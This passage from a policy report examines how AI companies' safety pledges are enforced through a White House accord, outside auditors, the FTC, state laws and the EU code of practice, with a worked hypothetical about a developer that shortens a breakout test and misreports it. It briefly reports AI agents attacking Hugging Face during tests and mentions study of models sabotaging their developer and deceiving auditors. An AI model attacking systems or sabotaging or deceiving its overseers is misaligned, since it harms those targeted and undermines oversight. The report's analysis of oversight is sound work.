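2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and to see that any problems are fixed;
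3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same thing;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Axios summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that "it may make sense" to turn the four points into law over time, but did not ask for a law now.

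The third point is also easier to satisfy than it looks. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. Suppose a developer designs a filter to stop half of all requests for help with malware. If it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the filter is operating as intended. The report goes to the board committee, and the signatories did not promise to publish it.

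On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on dates, which CNA lists. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" for a board committee meeting that reviews compliance |

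Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting does make one promise easy to check, because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they need any standards, and the White House called those standards "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own.

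### What a real audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding kind of audit, in which the auditor needs access to the company's private information, independence from the company, and a standard to measure the company against.

Auditors need access to a company's internal work because the most serious failures may never reach the public product. In 2025 most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer does. They could test it with 10,000 dangerous questions, but they could not see what the company was doing with a newer, unreleased model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so nobody could have found the problem by examining ChatGPT. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and study how a company trains its models, divides its computing power and made its management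 decisions. To protect secrets, part of the audit team could read the most sensitive papers on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception on any important point. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. They recommend the lowest level for all frontier developers and, as a near-term goal, the second-lowest for the companies closest to the state of the art. They think the lowest level was the best the industry had managed by the end of 2025. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models might sabotage its work. If the accord's auditors do no better, they will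 mostly be checking what the companies say about themselves.

AI auditing lacks standards more than anything else. Accountants check a company's books against rules the company did not write, but AI auditors have few such rules. Business Standard points out that the accord leaves standards to regular meetings among the signatories. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. California passed laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. That should help companies and regulators avoid incompetent auditors, but competent auditors still need standards to audit against.

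Audits also go out of date, because developers often change their models and the software around them. A conclusion that was correct at the time may mislead people within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Under this rule, a company that retrained a model in May could no longer advertise its audit from March.

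Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they could gain from a larger market for audits. However, they propose strict oversight of auditors and say that auditing does not replace regulation.

### Who pays the auditor

Each of the accord's signatories will hire, and presumably pay, its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues use the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients.

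Frontier AI has so few companies that it is hard for an auditor to avoid depending on each client. Suppose one auditor works for all six signatories and each pays it the same fee. If it lost one client over a harsh report, it would lose a sixth of its income. An accountancy firm with 600 clients paying equal fees would lose a sixth of 1%.

Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, standardise contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want a body to oversee auditors, like the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They think other ways of paying auditors need urgent study. One possibility is a common fund, from which a public body would pay auditors and decide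 which of them examined which company. An auditor could then not lose a client over a harsh report, though a company could stop contributing to the fund unless a law or contract prevented it.

Paid certification can work without a law if customers insist on it. Manufacturers pay testing organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories because buyers avoid products that lack a trusted mark. A hospital could likewise refuse to buy an AI model that nobody had audited. Customer pressure protects people best against dangers that worry customers, such as leaks of patients' records, but a hospital has much less reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a virus.

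### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year may miss what an embedded evaluator would notice, such as an argument between safety staff and managers over a launch date. Little is public about the terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI admit such evaluators. The main evidence so far is Mowshowitz's report that neither company gives the full access it described.

Outsiders with inside access have already told the public things it could not otherwise have learned. METR relied on such access to estimate Anthropic's progress and to count the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Both companies allowed an unflattering result to become public.

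But both companies had agreed to let METR in. The harder test is whether an evaluator can publish a finding the company wants to keep quiet, and whether the company can then end the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues found that in 2025 evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator who wants to keep working with a company has a reason to object only to the most serious problems. Evaluators and auditors also cannot stop a release, but they can make it harder for a company to ignore a warning in secret.

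### Broken promises as consumer deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat breaking a voluntary pledge as deception if the pledge was likely to affect what consumers do. The accord may have made such a case easier, because its signatories said the four points would give their customers confidence in the technology. A company that named an auditor and then denied it access would find it hard to argue that the promise was never meant for consumers.

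The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order forbidding the company to repeat the deception, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had misled users about their privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. An AI company could therefore break a safety pledge once with little direct financial penalty, but it would have to be much more careful afterwards.

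An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but an investigation may end without a case. The government's attitude is also unclear. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Days later Trump made the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, one of the leaders of a task force whose aims include keeping America ahead in AI.

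### State laws that bind a company to its own policy

California goes further by making it illegal for a large developer to violate its own safety framework, even if it misled no one. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to follow their frameworks.

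The company still writes the framework. The act lists subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk and the protection of model weights, but lets the company set the thresholds. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

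The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a large developer. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

California does not seem to have collected a penalty under SB 53 yet, but outsiders have begun to use the act. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, The Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it required these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack rely mainly on a California law against computer intrusion. According to Duball, they also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself on the grounds that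 its agents acted autonomously. They cannot collect the act's penalties, which only the attorney general can seek.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on similarly large developers from 1 January 2027. They must report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028 under its SB 315, so a company will no longer be the only judge of whether it followed its framework.

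Brundage and colleagues compared the California and New York laws with four kinds of risk that they think an audit should cover. Both laws fully cover the theft of models and data, and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The federal government may also try to overturn state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. He also ordered officials to attach conditions to some federal broadband money, so a state could lose funds for enforcing a law the administration dislikes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the task force would have to persuade a judge. But a company that expects the task force to win has less reason to spend money on complying.

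### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than SB 53 and allows much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Even developers based outside the EU have to assess and reduce serious risks if they offer such a model there.

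The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, follow it, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that the chapter covers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

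The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the autumn of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to bring a case and does not seem to have fined any of them yet.

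A developer might avoid such laws by staying under the computing threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways other researchers have identified, such as further training a smaller existing model. A developer can also let a model use far more computing power on each answer after release. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might then take only 10^24, which is below both thresholds. He concludes that thresholds are useful for deciding which models to look at first, but that regulators also need to watch how companies use a model after training.

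### A missed test

Suppose a developer called Calder earns $20 billion a year. It promises in its framework that specialists will spend two weeks trying to make each new model break out of its test environment before release. After a rival announces a launch, Calder's managers cut the test to three days, release the model and falsely state in a published report that the full test took place. Nothing goes wrong. Calder has signed both the accord and the EU code, and its model is above both computing thresholds.

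Under the accord, Calder's internal team should notice the short test and report it to the board committee. The external auditor might also notice if it asks for the test records. The committee should then make sure the company runs the missing days of testing. If the committee decides that three days were enough, nothing further happens. The public may never hear about the short test, and no official can impose a penalty.

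Under SB 53, Calder has broken the law even though nobody suffered harm. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million each for the missed test and the false report, but $2 million is less than an hour of Calder's revenue. The attorney general would also first have to find out, and Calder has no incident to report because there was no accident. The best chance of finding out is probably through a member of the safety staff, whom the act protects from retaliation for reporting a violation. Calder could have avoided most of the trouble by rewriting its framework to allow a three-day test and publishing the change within 30 days.

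In the EU, Calder has to send the AI Office a report on the model, and officials can ask for the records behind it. The largest possible fine is $600 million. The missed days would break the AI Act only if the Commission decided that Calder had not assessed and reduced the risk well enough, and it might accept three days of good testing as sufficient. For a first lapse that hurt nobody, the Commission would more likely order Calder to finish the test than impose a fine near the maximum, although the false report would count against the company.

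The size of the penalty can affect the decision. If releasing the model 11 days early is worth $50 million, managers who care only about money will do so even if they are sure to pay California's $2 million penalty. They will wait if they think they have more than a 1 in 12 chance of paying the full European fine.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If Calder had promised only to test "as appropriate", its three-day test would not have broken its promise, and California would have had no case over the missing days. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to write vague ones. This worry is serious because specific promises are the ones outsiders can check.

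There is some evidence that legal liability leads companies to hedge their promises. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic keeps one framework for California's law and another "for real", which fits this. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also dropped its strict promise to pause, though it gave competition as its reason. Liability probably strengthens an existing habit, since companies were hedging before any law made their frameworks binding. OpenAI's clause about matching rivals and the vague wording that SaferAI criticised both date from 2025 or earlier.

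California's penalty is too small to worry a large developer. Lawsuits by people harmed by a model are a bigger risk, since a company that skipped its own safety step will look careless to a jury. Duball reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawyers concerned about such claims may well advise companies to promise as little as possible.

Lawmakers can make it harder for companies to promise little by specifying what their promises must cover. The European code sets out in some detail what a framework has to contain, so a signatory that writes a vague one is already breaking its agreement. Audits can have the same effect if, as Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors compare a company with the industry's best practice as well as with its own policy. A developer that had promised almost nothing would then do badly.

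Penalties could also be higher for concealment than for failure. California caps the penalty at $1 million both for a missed test and for a false report about it. If the cap were $1 million for missing the test and $100 million for lying about it, Calder could promise a two-week test with less fear. When the rival's launch came, Calder could admit that it had tested for only three days and pay a small fine, but it would have a strong reason not to call the test complete.
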